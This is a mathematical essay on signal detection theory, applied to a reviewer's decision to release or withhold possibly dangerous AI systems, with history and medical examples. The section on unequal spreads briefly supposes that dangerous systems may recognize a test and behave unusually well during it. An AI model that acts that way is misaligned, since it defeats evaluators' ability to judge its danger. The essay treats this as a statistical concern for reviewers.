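If the receiver picks up 1.2, −0.3 and 0.4 volts, Σxs is 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.9 and ½Σs² is 1.5, so the likelihood ratio is e^0.4, or about 1.5. If the middle voltage had been +0.3, the average voltage would have been higher, but the likelihood ratio would have dropped to about 0.8 because the input would have matched the signal less closely. The receiver only has to multiply the input by a stored copy of the signal, add up the products and compare the total with a cutoff.

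The arithmetic is this simple because the noise is normal, or Gaussian. Peterson and colleagues assumed Gaussian noise in all seven cases they worked out. Rudnick (1958), in *Detection in Non-Gaussian Background*, noted that the general theory needs a probability density over all the numbers that describe the input, and there are usually a great many. If the noise is Gaussian, measurable quantities such as its power and correlations are enough to specify that density.

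David Van Meter and David Middleton also published in 1954, applying Wald's decision theory to signal reception. Ashby and Wenger write that statistics and engineering merged at about the same time at MIT and the University of Michigan, where Peterson and Birdsall worked. According to Tanner, Middleton held that anyone faced with a probability of error is faced with a decision theory problem.

Tanner uses the term "ideal observer" for one that computes the likelihood ratio and applies the threshold without error. An ideal observer still makes mistakes because of the noise, but no other observer with the same input and goal can do better on average. Each combination of signal, noise and goal has its own ideal observer.

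This makes the ideal observer a useful benchmark for human performance. Tanner compared human listeners with ideal observers who had various fixed degrees of uncertainty about the signal, and found that the listeners improved too steeply with signal strength to match any one of them. He suspected that memory was the cause, since a listener has to remember a faint tone's frequency, phase, starting time and duration, and a strong tone refreshes that memory better than a weak one. So Tanner and his colleagues supplied some of this information. When they added a continuous tone of the right frequency and phase to the noise, the listeners' curve took on the slope of one of the ideal observers' curves. When they used a pulse that also marked the start and duration, the listeners performed like an ideal observer with some extra noise. Tanner acknowledged that the evidence for memory was indirect,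 because the term "memory" came from the model and other models could fit the same data.

### Four goals and one test

By 1954 engineers had several definitions of the best receiver. One followed Neyman and Pearson and fixed the false-alarm rate. Siegert's minimized the total number of errors. Woodward and Davies wanted a receiver that gave the probability that a signal was present. Peterson and colleagues showed that a receiver whose output is the likelihood ratio satisfies all of these definitions.

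This follows from the lemma, which guarantees that for any policy a reviewer is considering, some likelihood-ratio test has the same false-alarm rate and at least as high a hit rate. As long as more hits at the same false-alarm rate never make the result worse, the reviewer can therefore meet any goal with a likelihood-ratio test, and the choice of goal affects only the threshold.

The table applies four goals to the three-result example, with the same 1 percent prior and 1 to 20 cost ratio as before.

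| Goal | What the reviewer must supply | Threshold on the likelihood ratio | Best policy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | Prior odds and cost ratio | β*, here 4.95 | Act on alarming results |
| Highest percentage of correct decisions | Prior odds | Prior odds against danger, here 99 | Never act |
| Most hits with at most 5% false alarms | The permitted rate | Whatever value produces that rate, here anything from 2 up to 10 | Act on alarming results |
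| Lowest worst-case loss (minimax) | Cost ratio | The value that equalizes the expected loss in the two states, here 0.25 | Act on alarming and ambiguous results and a random 79% of clean ones |

Maximizing the percentage of correct decisions is a poor goal when danger is rare. In the example, never acting is right 99 percent of the time but misses every dangerous system. Swets and colleagues call maximizing the percentage correct "not a very useful goal" because it ignores how the correct decisions divide between the two states.

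The minimax policy has an expected loss of 0.83 whether the system is safe or dangerous, so its expected loss doesn't depend on the prior. If 1 percent of systems are dangerous, that is more than five times the 0.150 from acting on alarming results alone. The policy needs a random choice among clean results only because the test has so few outcomes. The same policy would be optimal for someone who thought that one system in six was dangerous, so a reviewer who adopts minimax to avoid guessing the prior is in effect using a very pessimistic one.

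Fixing the false-alarm rate also hides a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Swets and colleagues think this goal suits cases where someone can say that a rate of, for example, 10 percent is acceptable and anything higher is not. But at a prior of 1 percent, acting only on alarming results minimizes expected loss only if a miss is about 10 to 50 times as bad as a false alarm. At a prior of 10 percent, the range is 0.9 to 4.5 times. A reviewer who keeps the 5 percent limit as danger becomes more common therefore acts as if misses had become less serious.

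All four goals count all false alarms equally. Neyman and Pearson noted that this might not hold if the investigator had some further use for the accepted samples. If withholding some safe systems does more damage than withholding others, and the test results help identify which, the reviewer needs a threshold that varies with the result.

### The fixed sensory threshold

Psychologists already had the idea that perception is noisy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces it to Gustav Fechner, who explained in 1860 that people sometimes judge the lighter of two similar weights to be the heavier because the sensation of weight varies randomly from one trial to the next. But the classical account of detection also had a fixed threshold in the sensory system, which a stimulus had to cross to produce a sensation. In the strictest version, noise alone never crossed the threshold, so anyone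 who reported a signal when there was none was guessing.

That version leads to a simple correction for guessing. If a share p of signals cross the threshold, and the observer guesses yes on the rest as often as on noise, then

hit rate = p + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, offered a different account of how people detect a light against a uniform background. In signal detection theory, the observer's evidence varies continuously, with no fixed point below which it disappears, and the observer chooses how much evidence to require before saying yes.

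The two accounts can give different answers about which observer is better. The encyclopedia gives the example of a memory test with a mixture of old and new faces. One person recognizes 84 percent of the old faces but also calls 16 percent of the new ones old. Another has a hit rate of 98 percent and a false-alarm rate of 50 percent. Averaging the percentage correct on old and new faces gives 84 percent for the first person and 74 percent for the second. The correction for guessing reverses the order, giving 81 and 96 percent. Under signal detection theory with normal distributions of equal spread, the two are equally good at telling old faces from new, and the whole difference comes from the second person's greater willingness to say "old".

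To find out which account was right, experimenters kept the signal the same and changed how often it appeared or what observers gained or lost from each outcome. Hits and false alarms rose and fell together. The threshold theory can also explain this, since more guessing raises both, but the two theories predict different amounts of change. Suppose the cautious person in the memory test starts to lose money for false alarms and cuts them to 2 percent. The threshold theory predicts that hits will fall only from 84 to 81 percent, since the person is only guessing less. Signal detection theory predicts a fall to about 47 percent, because a stricter cutoff also excludes many real signals.

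Peterson and colleagues had already named the graph that shows this, the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cutoff moves. The threshold theory predicts a straight line and signal detection theory predicts a curve, and observers produced curves. Ashby and Wenger report that thousands of applications have since confirmed the theory's prediction that changing the payoffs mostly moves the cutoff, while changing the strength of the signal mostly alters sensitivity. However, people often don't move the cutoff far enough.

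In another experiment at Michigan, observers chose which of four time intervals contained a flash, then made a second choice. If a flash that failed to cross the threshold gave the observer no information, a second choice after a wrong first one should be right one time in three. Observers did clearly better than that. These results count against a threshold that noise never crosses. A theory in which noise sometimes crosses the threshold predicts an ROC curve made of two straight segments, which is much harder to distinguish from a smooth one.

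### Green and Swets, and who derived the formula

David Green and John Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) became the standard statement of the theory, and writers often cite it for the threshold formula, as Ashby and Wenger do. The Association for Psychological Science's short profile *John Swets* calls him the "intellectual father" of signal detection theory. It says he borrowed the idea from wartime radar experts, but credits him and his colleagues with the ROC curve.

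In their 2000 article, Swets and his co-authors credit Peterson, Birdsall and Fox with deriving the formula within signal detection theory, with "more algebra than we want to repeat". The article's version adds costs to benefits where β* subtracts one cost from another. The two agree because costs are positive numbers in the article's version and benefits are negative costs in β*.

According to Acoustics Today (2021), Peterson and Birdsall of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group wrote the mathematical papers on ideal detectors, and their colleague Tanner applied them to the senses. Green, then a graduate student, and Swets, a new assistant professor, extended Tanner's work into a general theory of how people detect and distinguish stimuli. The theory separated changes in the cutoff from changes in sensitivity, which Swets explained allowed researchers to combine data from different experimental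 procedures.

In 2020, Green was still unhappy with how people taught the theory. In a letter that Acoustics Today quotes, he stressed that an observer's sensations are private and that the only objective fact on any trial is the response. An experimenter who counts only hits cannot tell a sensitive observer from one who always says yes.

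## From likelihood ratio to a cutoff on a score

β* is a threshold on the likelihood ratio, but most tests of an AI system produce a score, such as a count of harmful answers or an average rating from a panel of graders. To apply β*, the reviewer has to find the cutoff, x*, which is the score at which the likelihood ratio equals β*. This takes only a few lines of algebra if the scores of safe and dangerous systems follow two normal distributions with the same spread. Without that assumption a single cutoff may not be the best policy at all.

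### The cutoff for two normal distributions

We can shift and rescale the scores so that those of safe systems have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of dangerous systems then have a mean of d′, the sensitivity of the test, and also a standard deviation of 1. For example, if safe systems average 30 points and dangerous ones 50, with a standard deviation of 10 points in each group, d′ is 2. Landy notes that shifting or rescaling the scores this way does not change the likelihood ratio or any of the error rates.

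The two probability densities at a score of x are

P(x | safe) = exp(−x²/2) / √(2π)

P(x | dangerous) = exp(−(x − d′)²/2) / √(2π)

Dividing the second by the first cancels the √(2π), and taking logarithms gives

ln LR(x) = x²/2 − (x − d′)²/2 = d′x − d′²/2

This is a straight line that rises with x, so the likelihood ratio exceeds β* exactly when the score exceeds some cutoff. Setting ln LR(x*) equal to ln β* and solving for x* gives

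x* = (ln β*) / d′ + d′/2

If 1 percent of systems are dangerous and a miss causes 20 times the loss of a false alarm, β* is 4.95. With a d′ of 2, x* is 1.60/2 + 1 = 1.80, or 48 points on the original scale. The reviewer then acts on 58 percent of dangerous systems and 3.6 percent of safe ones. The expected loss is 0.01 × 20 × 0.42 + 0.99 × 0.036, or 0.120 per system, compared with 0.200 for releasing every system.

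β* is the product of the prior odds and the cost ratio, so ln β* is the sum of their logarithms, and each shifts the cutoff separately. The cutoff starts at d′/2, here 1.00, midway between the two means. The rarity of danger raises it by ln(99)/2, or 2.30, and the seriousness of a miss lowers it by ln(20)/2, or 1.50.

Many authors put the zero of the scale midway between the two means, which removes the term d′/2. The best cutoff is then (ln β*)/d′, as in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) and *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021). The second paper applies this formula to a task in which people had to tell a high tone from a low one. Correctly naming the high tone earned four times as much as correctly naming the low one, and d′ was about 3.5, so the best cutoff was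 ln(1/4)/3.5, or about 0.4 below the midpoint.

Both versions of the formula put the cutoff at the same score, but mixing them up increases the expected loss. The reviewer's cutoff is 0.80 on the centered scale. Someone who applied 0.80 to scores measured from the mean of the safe systems would stop 21 percent of safe systems and have an expected loss of 0.233, which is higher than the loss from never acting.

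### Estimating d′

In practice the reviewer has to estimate d′ from systems whose true state is known. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate are enough, if the normal model is right. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it. If the cutoff is at x, the false-alarm rate a is the share of safe scores above x, so x = −z(a). The hit rate is the share of dangerous scores above x, so d′ − x = z(hit rate). Adding the two equations gives

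d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

In Landy's example, an observer detects 47 of 60 signals and raises 21 false alarms on 60 trials without a signal. The z values of the hit and false-alarm rates are 0.784 and −0.385, so d′ is 1.17 and the cutoff is 0.385. The likelihood ratio at that cutoff is 0.79, so the observer behaves as if β* were slightly below 1.

The formula gives no finite value if the observer never makes one of the two errors, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. A common remedy is to add half a trial to each of the four counts. This works well enough with hundreds of trials, but with only a handful, the correction largely determines the answer. If a test flags all 5 known dangerous systems and none of 20 safe ones, the corrected d′ is 3.4. If it flags all of 50 dangerous systems and none of 200 safe ones, the corrected d′ is 5.1, even though the test made no errors in either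 case.

The value of d′ also determines how often a randomly chosen dangerous system would score higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The difference between their scores is normal with mean d′ and standard deviation √2, so the probability is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(y) is the share of a standard normal distribution below y. For a d′ of 2, this is 92 percent. This probability equals the area under the ROC curve, which researchers often report as a summary of how good a test is.

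### How much a misplaced cutoff costs

The table shows what happens in the example as the cutoff moves. The last column gives how many times worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm for each cutoff to be the best one.

| Cutoff | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Expected loss | Best if a miss is this many times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 0.189 | 99 |
| 1.4 | 8.1% | 72.6% | 0.135 | 44 |
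| 1.8 | 3.6% | 57.9% | 0.120 | 20 |
| 2.2 | 1.4% | 42.1% | 0.130 | 9 |

Moving the cutoff by 0.4 in either direction changes the hit rate by about 15 percentage points but raises the expected loss by only 8 to 13 percent. The reason is that the systems affected by a small move all have likelihood ratios close to β*, where acting and not acting are about equally good. Raising the cutoff by a tiny amount dx changes the expected loss by

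[P(dangerous) × M × P(x | dangerous) − P(safe) × F × P(x | safe)] × dx

where M and F are again the net costs of a miss and a false alarm. The bracket is zero at x*. Close to x*, the extra loss therefore grows with the square of the mistake, and a cutoff that is off by 0.1 adds less than 1 percent.

This is good news for anyone who has to guess the prior. A reviewer who thinks that 2 percent of systems are dangerous, when the truth is 1 percent, will put the cutoff at 1.45 and have an expected loss of 0.131. One who thinks it is half a percent will put it at 2.15 and have an expected loss of 0.128. The same goes for getting the cost ratio wrong by a factor of two, since only the product matters. (Some psychologists use this flatness to explain why people don't move their cutoffs far enough.)

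Larger errors in the cutoff can remove most or all of the benefit of testing. A cutoff of 1.0, midway between the two means, loses most of that benefit, and a cutoff of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.209, which is higher than the loss from releasing everything untested.

The percentage of correct decisions is a poor goal when danger is rare, and it can also be misleading when the two states are equally common. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, simulate a person with a d′ of 2 judging whether faces are angry, when half of them are and false alarms are penalized more heavily than misses. Moving from the most accurate cutoff to the one with the highest average payoff lowers accuracy from 84 to 82 percent but raises the payoff from 7.1 to 7.5 points. In the reviewer's case, the most accurate cutoff is 3.30, which has an expected loss of 0.181.

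### The slope of the ROC curve

A reviewer with a plot of the ROC curve can find the best cutoff from the graph, because the slope of the curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio at the corresponding cutoff. To prove this, write h for the hit rate. With a cutoff at x, a and h are the areas under the two densities to the right of x. Raising the cutoff shrinks each area at a rate equal to the height of its density:

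da/dx = −P(x | safe)

dh/dx = −P(x | dangerous)

Dividing the second by the first gives the slope:

dh/da = P(x | dangerous) / P(x | safe) = LR(x)

This proof doesn't require normal distributions. *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* (Medlock and Oppenheim, 2020) gives it for any continuous score. As a check, lowering the cutoff in the example from 1.8 to 1.7 adds 3.87 percentage points of hits and 0.86 points of false alarms. The ratio of these is about 4.5, which is between the likelihood ratios at the two cutoffs, 4.95 at 1.8 and 4.06 at 1.7.

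The costs and the prior come in as a set of straight lines on the same graph. The expected loss of a policy, derived earlier, was

Loss = Loss(never act) − P(dangerous) × M × (h − β* × a)

Fix the loss at some value and solve for h:

h = β* × a + [Loss(never act) − Loss] / [P(dangerous) × M]

Every combination of hit rate and false-alarm rate on this line has the same expected loss. All such lines are parallel, with a slope of β*, and higher lines have lower losses. In the example, the equation is h = 4.95a + 1 − 5 × Loss. Never acting corresponds to the bottom left corner of the graph, which is on the line for a loss of 0.200. This test is on the line for a loss of 0.120, which meets the vertical axis at a hit rate of 0.40. A test that caught 40 percent of dangerous systems with no false alarms would therefore have the same expected loss as this one, which catches 58 percent but has some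 false alarms.

The best policy is the point on the ROC curve that lies on the highest of these lines. That line must be tangent to the curve, because if it crossed the curve, part of the curve would lie above it and a reviewer could do better by moving to that part. The slope of the curve at the best point therefore equals β*, which is the condition Kaivanto and Steel state for the best operating point. Since the slope is also the likelihood ratio, this is the same rule as before.

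The graph also works for tests with only a few possible results. The ROC curve of the earlier test with clean, ambiguous and alarming results has three straight segments, whose slopes are the three likelihood ratios. A line with a slope of 4.95 touches the curve at the corner between the segments with slopes of 10 and 2, which corresponds to the reviewer acting only on alarming results.

### Weaker and stronger tests

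β* doesn't depend on how good the test is, but the cutoff does. The next table gives the best cutoff for four values of d′. It compares the example, where β* is 4.95, with a case in which 10 percent of systems are dangerous and the cost ratio is the same, so that β* is 0.45. "Acts on" gives the share of dangerous systems and then the share of safe ones.

| d′ | Cutoff if β* = 4.95 | Acts on | Cutoff if β* = 0.45 | Acts on |
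|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.03 | 83%, 2.1% | 1.23 | 96%, 11% |
| 2 | 1.80 | 58%, 3.6% | 0.60 | 92%, 27% |
| 1 | 2.10 | 14%, 1.8% | −0.30 | 90%, 62% |
| 0.5 | 3.45 | 0.2%, 0.03% | −1.35 | 97%, 91% |

As the test gets worse, the reviewer moves toward the decision they would make without it. They release nearly everything when β* is above 1 and withhold nearly everything when β* is below 1. Kaivanto and Steel find the equivalent of withholding nearly everything in screening for lead poisoning, where β* is 0.43 and the optimal false-alarm rate approaches 100 percent as the test becomes uninformative.

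Lynn and Barrett compare this to walking barefoot through a cluttered room. People go more slowly in dim light only because objects are harder to tell from clear floor. There are just as many objects, and stepping on one hurts just as much. In their numerical example, with a β of 4, the best cutoff is 0.7 above the midpoint when d′ is 2.0 and 1.2 above it when d′ is 1.1. So a person with an extreme cutoff may be responding correctly to poor evidence rather than exaggerating the prior or the harm of errors.

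A better test can also lead the reviewer to stop more safe systems. In the example, raising d′ from 1 to 2 doubles the false-alarm rate, from 1.8 to 3.6 percent. With the weaker test, hardly any score justifies acting, so the reviewer stops few systems, whether safe or dangerous. Despite the extra false alarms, the better test reduces the expected loss from 0.191 to 0.120.

Most of the benefit comes only once the test is fairly good. With no test, the loss is 0.200. The first unit of d′ reduces it by 0.009, and the second by a further 0.071. A weak test is therefore of little use when β* is far from 1, even if it is cheap to run.

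If the distributions are exactly normal, the reviewer never ignores the test completely, because a high enough score always has a likelihood ratio above β*. I would not put much weight on this. At a d′ of 0.5, the rule is to act on scores above 3.45, which about one safe system in 3,500 would reach. Very few test programmes will have enough safe systems to check whether the normal curve holds that far out.

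### When the two groups have different spreads

So far both groups have had the same standard deviation. Dangerous systems might well vary more than safe ones, if there are many ways to be dangerous. Suppose their scores have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, while safe scores still have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The log likelihood ratio is now

ln LR(x) = x²/2 − (x − μ)²/(2σ²) − ln σ

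The two x² terms cancel only if σ is 1. Otherwise the right-hand side is a quadratic, which can equal ln β* at two different scores:

x = [−μ ± σ√(μ² + 2(σ² − 1) ln(σβ*))] / (σ² − 1)

If σ is above 1, the reviewer should act on scores above the higher value and also on scores below the lower one. With μ = 2, σ = 2 and β* = 0.45, the best policy is to act on scores above 0.56 or below −1.89 and release the systems in between. A score of −3 is about twice as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one, because safe systems' scores cluster around 0 while dangerous systems' scores are spread widely enough for a few to fall that low. At the low end of the scale, a higher score therefore means less danger. Using both cutoffs gives an expected loss of 0.705, compared with 0.730 for the best single cutoff.

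If σ is below 1, the reviewer should act only on scores between the two values at which the likelihood ratio equals β*. With μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and β* = 4.95, these values are 1.58 and 3.75, so a score of 4 would not be a reason to act. A reviewer who gets this result should probably question the statistical model of the scores before releasing the system.

A wide spread in the scores of dangerous systems also limits how strongly a score can indicate that a system is safe. When μ and σ are both 2, the likelihood ratio reaches its minimum of 0.26 at a score of −0.67. If β* is below 0.26, the reviewer should withhold every system, whatever it scores. At a cost ratio of 1 to 20, this happens when more than about 16 percent of systems are dangerous. With equal spreads, a low enough score would always justify release.

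Unequal spreads are common, and the stimulus that people are trying to detect often has the wider one. Under the normal model, plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) for several cutoffs gives a straight line with a slope of 1/σ. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, collected such plots from experimental psychology and from practical fields such as medical imaging and weather forecasting. Straight lines fitted well, but their slopes mostly ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. The slopes were between 0.71 and 0.89 for four people detecting flashes of light, and were 0.67 and 0.71 for memory of words.

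Swets acknowledged that this was awkward for the theory, since the likelihood ratio then exceeds 1 at both ends of the scale. He thought that it usually distorted the ROC curve only slightly, and only at its edges. The reviewer's example supports this. A slope of 0.7 corresponds to a σ of about 1.4, and with μ = 2 and a β* of 4.95, the lower edge is at −6.1, a score that practically no system would get. Even with σ = 2, where the lower edge is at −3.48, using it reduces the expected loss by only 0.3 percent.

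The lower edge matters more when β* is low, as in the case where it is 0.45, or when there is a specific reason to expect very low scores from dangerous systems. If some of these systems recognize the test and behave unusually well during it, their scores could cluster at the bottom of the scale. A normal curve with a wider spread would describe that cluster poorly, but the rule to act wherever the likelihood ratio exceeds β* would still apply.

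### When a single cutoff is enough

If the likelihood ratio always increases with the score, the optimal rule for any β* is a single cutoff on the score. Normal distributions with equal spreads are one example. Landy mentions counts that follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. Suppose safe systems give 1 harmful answer per test on average and dangerous ones give 4. The likelihood ratio for a count of x is then 4ˣ × e⁻³, which quadruples with each extra harmful answer. The ratio is 3.2 for three harmful answers and 12.7 for four, so if β* is 4.95, the reviewer should act on four or more.

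Swets points out that any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order, such as taking their logarithms, leaves the ROC curve unchanged. So the cutoff formula can be useful even if the scores themselves don't look normal, as long as some such transformation makes the scores in both groups normal with equal spreads.

A reviewer can tell from the shape of the ROC curve whether a single cutoff is enough, without knowing the two distributions. Lowering the cutoff moves the reviewer along the curve from left to right, and the slope at each point is the likelihood ratio at that cutoff. If the curve is concave, meaning that it keeps getting flatter from left to right, the likelihood ratio falls with the score. Medlock and Oppenheim use this argument to prove that if the curve made by moving a single cutoff is concave, no other way of using the score can beat a single cutoff.

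If the curve has a dent, a better policy exists, and they show how to build it. Pick a threshold on the likelihood ratio, find all the stretches of the curve that are at least that steep, and join them end to end. Here is a small example with three bands of scores:

| Score | Share of dangerous systems | Share of safe systems | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Middle | 20% | 60% | 0.33 |
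| Low | 50% | 35% | 1.43 |

A reviewer limited to a single cutoff can act on high scores, on high and middle scores, or on everything. Acting on high and middle scores catches 50 percent of dangerous systems and stops 65 percent of safe ones. Acting on high and low scores instead catches 80 percent of dangerous systems and stops only 40 percent of safe ones. The reviewer could also get around the dent by choosing at random between acting on high scores only and acting on everything, but at the same false-alarm rate of 40 percent, that would catch only 56 percent of dangerous systems.

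Gasparini and Sacchetto (2018) complain that everybody writes that ROC curves should be concave and everybody uses curves that are not. This is excusable when a curve is drawn from a few dozen systems, because it will have dents by chance, and a reviewer who reorders the scores to remove every dent is partly fitting noise. Medlock and Oppenheim also note that likelihood ratios are hard to estimate from data, because a small error in the denominator can produce a large error in the ratio. Here the denominator is the density of safe scores, which is smallest at the extremes, where a second cutoff would usually go. Unless there is independent reason to think dangerous systems score unusually low, a single cutoff is probably the safer choice.

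## The rule in diagnostic medicine and in assessing dangerous people

Medicine took up signal detection theory in the 1960s, largely through the American radiologist Lee Lusted. A radiologist deciding whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumor has to trade misses against false alarms, just as the AI reviewer does, so the same rule applies with different labels. "Dangerous" becomes "diseased", and acting means treating the patient or ordering another test. The prior is the prevalence, the share of similar patients who have the disease. The net harm of a miss is whatever the patient would have gained from a correct diagnosis.

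Lusted argued in the New England Journal of Medicine that doctors could express their uncertainty about a diagnosis as a probability and their preferences among outcomes as numerical utilities. He valued the ROC curve because it separates how well someone can detect a disease from the other factors in the decision. Swets and colleagues wrote that Lusted's 1968 book on medical decision making promoted the threshold formula, but that few diagnosticians in 2000 knew of the formula or used it.

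### Choosing a test and a cutoff

Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, derived the rule for diagnosis and added the cost of the test itself, which can include money, radiation and the risk of complications. If doctors would otherwise leave the patient untreated, the net benefit of testing is

P(diseased) × M × hit rate − P(healthy) × F × false-alarm rate − cost of the test

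where M and F are again the net costs of a miss and a false alarm. The first two terms give the reduction in expected loss compared with never acting. In the AI reviewer's example, a test with a d′ of 2 reduced the expected loss from 0.200 to 0.120, so it would be worth running only if it cost less than 0.08 of a false alarm.

Doctors usually leave a patient untreated when they lack information, but Metz and colleagues give an exception. If someone is bitten by a dog that may have rabies, doctors treat them unless there is evidence against rabies. Metz and colleagues also warn against adding up the risks of death from the disease, the test and the treatment, because a person can die only once. Adding works well enough when each risk is small.

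*Basic Principles of ROC Analysis* (Metz, 1978) brought these ideas together in an introduction to the subject. *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) compares two tests on the same 1,200 patients, of whom 200 have the disease. Test A finds 140 of the diseased patients and raises 100 false alarms. Test B finds 80 and raises 40. Both tests classify 1,040 patients correctly, so they are equally accurate. But A finds 60 more diseased patients and raises 60 more false alarms, so it is the better test whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm.

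The same test may also need different cutoffs in different clinics. Swets and colleagues compare two hypothetical ways of reading mammograms. The strict way catches 80 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 20 percent of healthy women, while the lenient way catches 95 percent and wrongly flags 50 percent. They put the prevalence of breast cancer at about 3 percent in broad screening and 33 percent in a referral hospital. For every 1,000 women screened, lenient reading would find 4.5 more cancers and raise 291 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is at least about 65 times as bad as a false alarm. For every 1,000 women at the referral hospital, it would find about 50 more cancers and raise 201 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is at least about four times as bad as a false alarm.

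A common shortcut is to pick the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity (the medical term for the hit rate) and specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate). That sum is highest where the ROC curve has a slope of 1, so using this shortcut means assuming that β* is 1. *Diagnostic tests 3*, a note for doctors on ROC curves, warns that this cutoff is not necessarily the best choice, because the sum leaves out the prevalence and how bad each kind of error is.

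### Tuberculosis and lead poisoning

Lusted asked physicians how they valued correct diagnoses and errors in tuberculosis screening, and from their answers estimated a cost ratio of 1/400, meaning that a miss was 400 times as bad as a false alarm. According to Kaivanto and Steel, the physicians' valuations covered the benefits of a correct diagnosis to the patient and to society, but also to the physician's own self-esteem, reputation and fee. A health ministry might well want to leave out the benefits to the physician.

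Kaivanto and Steel apply this ratio to three populations, using a test with a d′ of 1. Some of their printed error rates, such as the American false-alarm rate of 1.59 percent, are slightly wrong, so the table uses rates recalculated from the cutoff formula.

| Population | Cases per 100,000 | β* | Cutoff | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 5.0 | 2.11 | 1.7% | 13.4% |
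| Romania, 2006 | 118 | 2.1 | 1.25 | 10.5% | 40.1% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia, 2009 | 870 | 0.28 | −0.76 | 77.5% | 96.0% |

Every row uses the same test and the same judgment about costs, so prevalence alone moves the best policy from ignoring all but the highest scores to acting on most of the population. At this cost ratio, β* falls below 1 once prevalence exceeds about 0.25 percent, so doctors in Lusaka should act unless the test suggests that the patient is healthy.

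A test this weak is of little use in the United States. Among 100,000 people, it would find about 7 of the 50 cases and raise about 1,750 false alarms. Using it would reduce the expected loss by less than 5 percent compared with not screening. A test with a d′ of 2 would find 29 of the cases.

In Lusaka the rule would send about 77,000 healthy people in every 100,000 for further tests or treatment. Kaivanto and Steel keep the American cost ratio only to make the countries comparable, and it is unlikely to be right for Lusaka. The rule also assumes a fixed cost for each false alarm. If clinics can examine only a few thousand people a month, each false alarm delays someone else's diagnosis, so its cost rises with the number of false alarms.

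For lead poisoning, the four dollar costs given earlier and a prevalence of 12 percent produced a β* of 0.43. Kaivanto and Steel took the costs from a 1991 analysis by DeBaun and Sox, which separated direct medical costs from indirect ones, such as lost earnings later in life. The direct cost of a miss is only $63, because nobody treats the patient, while the direct cost of a hit is $1,463. If only direct costs were counted, the net cost of a miss would be −$1,400, which would imply that doctors should never act on the test. The indirect costs, $6,096 for a miss and $2,898 for a hit, reverse that conclusion. With all the costs included, β* would rise above 1 if prevalence fell below about 5.5 percent.

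### Where doctors get their cost ratios

Cantor and colleagues reviewed the medical literature in *A comparison of C/B ratios* (1999) and found only two studies that had explicitly calculated a cost ratio, along with 11 that relied on an overall educated guess. The ratios ranged from Lusted's 0.0025 for tuberculosis to 2.7 for filling decayed teeth. In the dental case, a false alarm is worse than a miss, presumably because a dentist can't undo the drilling. For diseases that are directly life-threatening but curable, the ratios were all below 0.05.

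The review ranks these ratios in a table so that researchers can borrow one from a similar disease. This is better than ignoring the consequences of errors, but most of the entries are guesses. Borrowing a ratio from an equally serious but more treatable disease is also risky, because the net harm of a miss depends on how much treatment helps.

Another approach is to calculate which cost ratio would justify the thresholds doctors already use. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, did this for 28 emergency physicians triaging trauma patients. Their implied ratios ranged from 16 to 45 even after he excluded the most extreme 10 percent, so a patient's treatment depended partly on which physician was on duty.

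Doctors can disagree far more than this. Swets and colleagues cite a 1986 survey that asked the medical directors of AIDS testing centers how likely infection had to be before they would discuss a shorter life expectancy with a patient. A quarter would do so once the probability passed 15 percent, while half wanted at least 95 percent. By the formula for p*, the first group acted as if failing to warn an infected patient were about six times as bad as frightening an uninfected one, while the second acted as if frightening an uninfected patient were at least 19 times as bad as failing to warn an infected one. Some of the directors may have misunderstood the probabilities, which Swets and colleagues also suggest as a reason for such disagreements.

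### HIV tests

Early screening tests for HIV measured the optical density of a treated blood sample, and each manufacturer chose the density that counted as positive. Swets and colleagues could find no published reasons for these choices. They compare three widely used tests:

| Test | Likelihood ratio at the cutoff | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 17% | 95% |
| Second | 1.20 | 5% | 92% |
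| Third | 1.15 | 12% | 79% |

The first two tests were about equally accurate, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.97. The first detected slightly more infections than the second but produced more than three times as many false alarms. Swets and colleagues find it hard to see why regulators approved both for the same settings.

Manufacturers set the cutoffs for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. Clinics then used the same cutoffs to diagnose people, for whom a false alarm causes fear and further testing, and applied them to groups with very different rates of infection. The next table gives β* for four of these groups at two cost ratios.

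| Group | Infected per 100,000 | β* if both errors are equally bad | β* if a miss is 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk blood donors | 30 | 3,332 | 33 |
| High-risk blood donors | 95 | 1,052 | 11 |
| Military recruits | 150 | 666 | 6.7 |
| Methadone clinic visitors | 45,000 | 1.2 | 0.012 |

The second test's cutoff, at a likelihood ratio of 1.20, is optimal for methadone clinic visitors only if a miss is about as bad as a false alarm, and for military recruits only if a miss is about 555 times as bad. There is no obvious reason why missing an infection would be so much worse in a recruit.

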